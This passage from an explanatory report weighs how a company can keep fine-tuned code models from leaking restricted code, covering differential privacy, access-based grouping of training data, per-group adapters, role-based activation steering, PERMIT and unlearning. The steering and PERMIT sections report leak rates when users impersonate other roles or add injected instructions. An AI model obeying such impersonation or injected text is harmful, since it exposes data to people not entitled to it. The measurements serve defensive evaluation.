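The privacy parameter ε sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Leaving δ aside, one training example can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when it is 1, and about 22,000 when it is 10. The formal guarantee is almost worthless at ε = 10, although the training may still reduce memorisation in practice.

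To do this, the training software works out how each example would change the model and scales down any change above a fixed limit. It then averages the changes and adds random noise.

Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, tested the method in December 2025 on six code models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. They tuned adapters for each model on Python code from 25 repositories, once normally and once at each of the three values of ε above. They took 3,000 training passages of 100 tokens each, gave each model the first half of every passage, and had it generate the second half five times. They counted close copies as well as exact ones.

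Memorisation fell sharply even at ε = 10, and the stronger settings added little. The effect varied with the type of code, however. At ε = 10, memorisation of licences fell by about 70%, and memorisation of import statements, which list the libraries a program uses, almost disappeared. For control flow, the conditions and loops that determine what a program does, the reduction was only about 20%. That is the weakest protection for the code the insurer would most want to keep secret, such as its fraud checks. (Most of the memorised control flow consisted of close copies, though, and some of these may have been good guesses.)

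Catal and colleagues found no significant loss of quality on general programming tasks or on 45 tasks taken from the tuning data. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with six models their statistical test can detect a difference only if all six change in the same direction. A model that had learned nothing from the tuning would also keep its general programming score. The models did become worse at predicting held-out code from the same collection when ε was 0.1 or 1, so the noise reduced their quality somewhat.

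In their study of tampered base models, Zhang and colleagues found a much larger drop in quality. Their tuned Llama 3.1 8B solved 14.0% of a set of maths problems without differential privacy, but only 1.2% to 4.6% with it, at values of ε from 4 to 100. The method almost completely stopped extraction, but training took about one and a half times as much memory and time. Catal and colleagues, by contrast, measured no significant slowdown. The quality results may differ because the code models could already program, while the maths model depended more on what it learned in tuning. The insurer could measure the effect on its own agent by including a differentially private model in its test on past faults.

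The guarantee also covers only one example at a time. For a group of *n* examples, the parameter becomes *n*ε. If the insurer's fraud rules fill 50 training examples and ε is 1, the parameter for the rules as a whole is 50, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful. Bhatt and colleagues reject differential privacy as a substitute for access control partly for this reason, because the material an employee isn't allowed to see is often a large group of related documents.

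### Who may use the model

Bhatt and colleagues propose a stricter rule that only people entitled to read every document in the tuning data may use the model. This extends the idea behind their all-participants rule from retrieval to training.

The rule works however much the model has memorised, because even a model that reproduced all its tuning data would show users only what they could already open. The rule also covers paraphrases, which tests of exact extraction miss. The guarantee assumes that the access lists are correct and that the base model learned only from public data.

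Suppose the insurer has three repositories. Ana, Ben and Cho may read repository A, only Ana and Ben may read B, and all four employees, including Dev, may read C. The insurer could tune a model on any of these combinations:

| Training data | Who may use the model | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| C | Ana, Ben, Cho, Dev | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| A and C | Ana, Ben, Cho | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| A, B and C | Ana, Ben | 3 × 2 = 6 |

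A permitted pair is one user and one repository in the training data. Adding a repository gives the model more to learn from but can only reduce the number of people who may use it. Two of the options are tied at six pairs, so the insurer has to decide whether more training data or more users matters more. If Cho does most of the website repairs, a model that Cho can't use would be a poor choice, even if it learned a lot from B.

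The rule also covers people who receive the model's output. If any of them is outside the company, Bhatt and colleagues would have the software fall back on a public model without the company's tuning. This is a problem for the insurer's coding agent, because anyone who visits the website can read the code that runs in their browser. Under a strict reading, the insurer could use the tuned model only to write programs that stay on its servers.

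The Delft models rarely reproduced unique passages, so this strictness may be excessive for some code. A company might reasonably accept the small risk of letting a few more people use a model trained on ordinary website code that most developers can already read. It would be safer to leave the code for the fraud rules out of training and let the few developers who need it use retrieval.

### The search for a grouping

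If an administrator says who should have access to the model, software can select every document that all of those people may read. Otherwise, it has to choose the people and the documents together.

Bhatt and colleagues treat this as a problem about a graph, in which a line connects each document to each person or group that may read it. They look for a set of documents and a set of people in which every document has a line to every person. Mathematicians call this a biclique. Finding the one with the most lines is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case, so they use a shortcut:

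1. Take one of the access lists, such as B's list of Ana and Ben.
2. Collect every document that everyone on the list may read, here A, B and C.
3. Add anyone else who may read all of those documents, here nobody.
4. Discard the result if it has too few people or documents.
5. Repeat this for every different access list, and keep the result with the most permitted pairs.

Starting from A's list gives A and C for three people, and starting from C's list gives C for four. The shortcut therefore finds both six-pair options and returns one of them.

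The shortcut can also miss the best option. Suppose there are only two documents, one open to Ana, Ben and Cho and the other to Ana, Ben and Dev. Training on both would serve Ana and Ben, which makes four permitted pairs. But neither document's access list is just Ana and Ben, so the shortcut never tries that combination and finds only options with three pairs. Bhatt and colleagues expect the shortcut to work well in companies where a few groups control access to most documents.

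An initial version of the paper's solution is part of Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, a product that lets large companies tune models on their own data. The paper gives no figures for how much useful data the rule excludes at real customers, so a company would have to work this out from its own access lists.

### An adapter for each group

The four employees have nine permissions across the three repositories, and a single model can cover at most six of them. Separate adapters could cover all nine. The insurer would train one adapter on C for Dev, another on A and C for Cho, and a third on A, B and C for Ana and Ben. The adapters would share one base model, and ordinary software would check who is asking and load that person's adapter.

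Each adapter satisfies the access rule, so the guarantee is as strong as for a single model, provided the software never loads the wrong adapter. Adapters are small, but the models that Catal and colleagues tested had memorised code through them, so the insurer should protect the adapter files as carefully as the repositories themselves.

The drawback is the number of adapters. The insurer would train on C three times, and a company with 200 different combinations of access rights might need 200 adapters. Training one adapter per repository instead, and loading several at once for each user, would take fewer training runs, but adapters trained separately may not work well together.

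### Steering one model by role

In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) object that separate adapters take a lot of resources to train and are hard to update when permissions change. They use one model for everyone and alter its internal calculations according to the user's department. Their software records the model's average internal state for each department on sample questions. When a user's question looks risky, the software shifts the model's internal state towards the average for that user's department and away from the averages for the others.

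In tests with three models, users who pretended to have another role got past this control in 8% to 10% of attempts. When access rules in the prompt were the only protection, they succeeded in 28% to 31% of attempts.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, a later paper from much of the same team, train a small set of added parameters for each permission level. They tested this on questions about medical, financial and other records, with restricted details in the model's context:

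| Protection | Answers that leaked, Llama 3.1 8B | Answers that leaked, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Access rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% |
| PERMIT, better version | 0.0% | 2.5% |

When users added injected instructions, the better version leaked in 1.0% of answers on the Llama model.

This is a large improvement on writing the rules in a prompt, but it isn't access control. At a leak rate of 2.5%, an employee who asked 40 such questions a day would see restricted details about once a day. Sun and colleagues say that PERMIT offers no formal security guarantee and should strengthen existing access controls instead of replacing them.

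In the PERMIT tests, ordinary software could have removed the restricted details before the model read them. A filter like that can't remove code a model learned in training, so steering would be more valuable there, but PERMIT doesn't test that case. The insurer could still use steering to reduce accidental disclosures among people who are all entitled to the training data, for example by keeping personal details out of routine answers.

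### When access ends

Access lists change after training. Suppose Cho moves to another team and may no longer read repository A. Cho must also lose access to the model tuned on A and C. This happens immediately if the software checks the current access lists of all the training repositories each time someone uses the model. If the software instead relies on a list of permitted users saved when the insurer trained the model, Cho keeps access until somebody updates that list. Bhatt and colleagues leave the handling of changing permissions to future work.

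The rule works poorly when a model learns from many documents with separate access lists. If the insurer tuned a model on 20,000 such files and then restricted one of them because of a fraud investigation, nearly everyone would lose access to the whole model, whereas with retrieval they would lose access only to that file. Tuning therefore suits repositories that many people can read and whose access lists rarely change.

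Deleting data from a fine-tuned model is harder still. Suppose a software supplier ends its contract with the insurer and requires it to delete the supplier's code. The insurer can quickly remove the code from its repositories and search index, but the tuned model keeps whatever it learned from that code.

Training the model on other data won't reliably erase that code. Before tuning, the largest StarCoder2 model could complete 54.9% of a set of passages from its original training data when given 250-token openings. After three epochs on different code, it could still complete 23.5%. These passages all had more than three copies in the original data, so they may have been unusually hard to erase. A failed extraction doesn't prove that a passage is gone, since a longer opening may bring it back.

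Salerno and colleagues recommend developing unlearning methods, which try to remove the influence of particular data from a model without retraining it. Until such a method is guaranteed to work, the dependable solution is to delete every model and adapter that learned from the code, including backups, and train replacements from the original base model. Adapters make this much cheaper, because the insurer has to replace only those that learned from the deleted code. It must also remove any training examples that a model generated from that code.

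All of this requires the insurer to record which files went into which adapter, starting before the first training run. Without that record, a single deletion request could force the insurer to retrain every tuned model it has.
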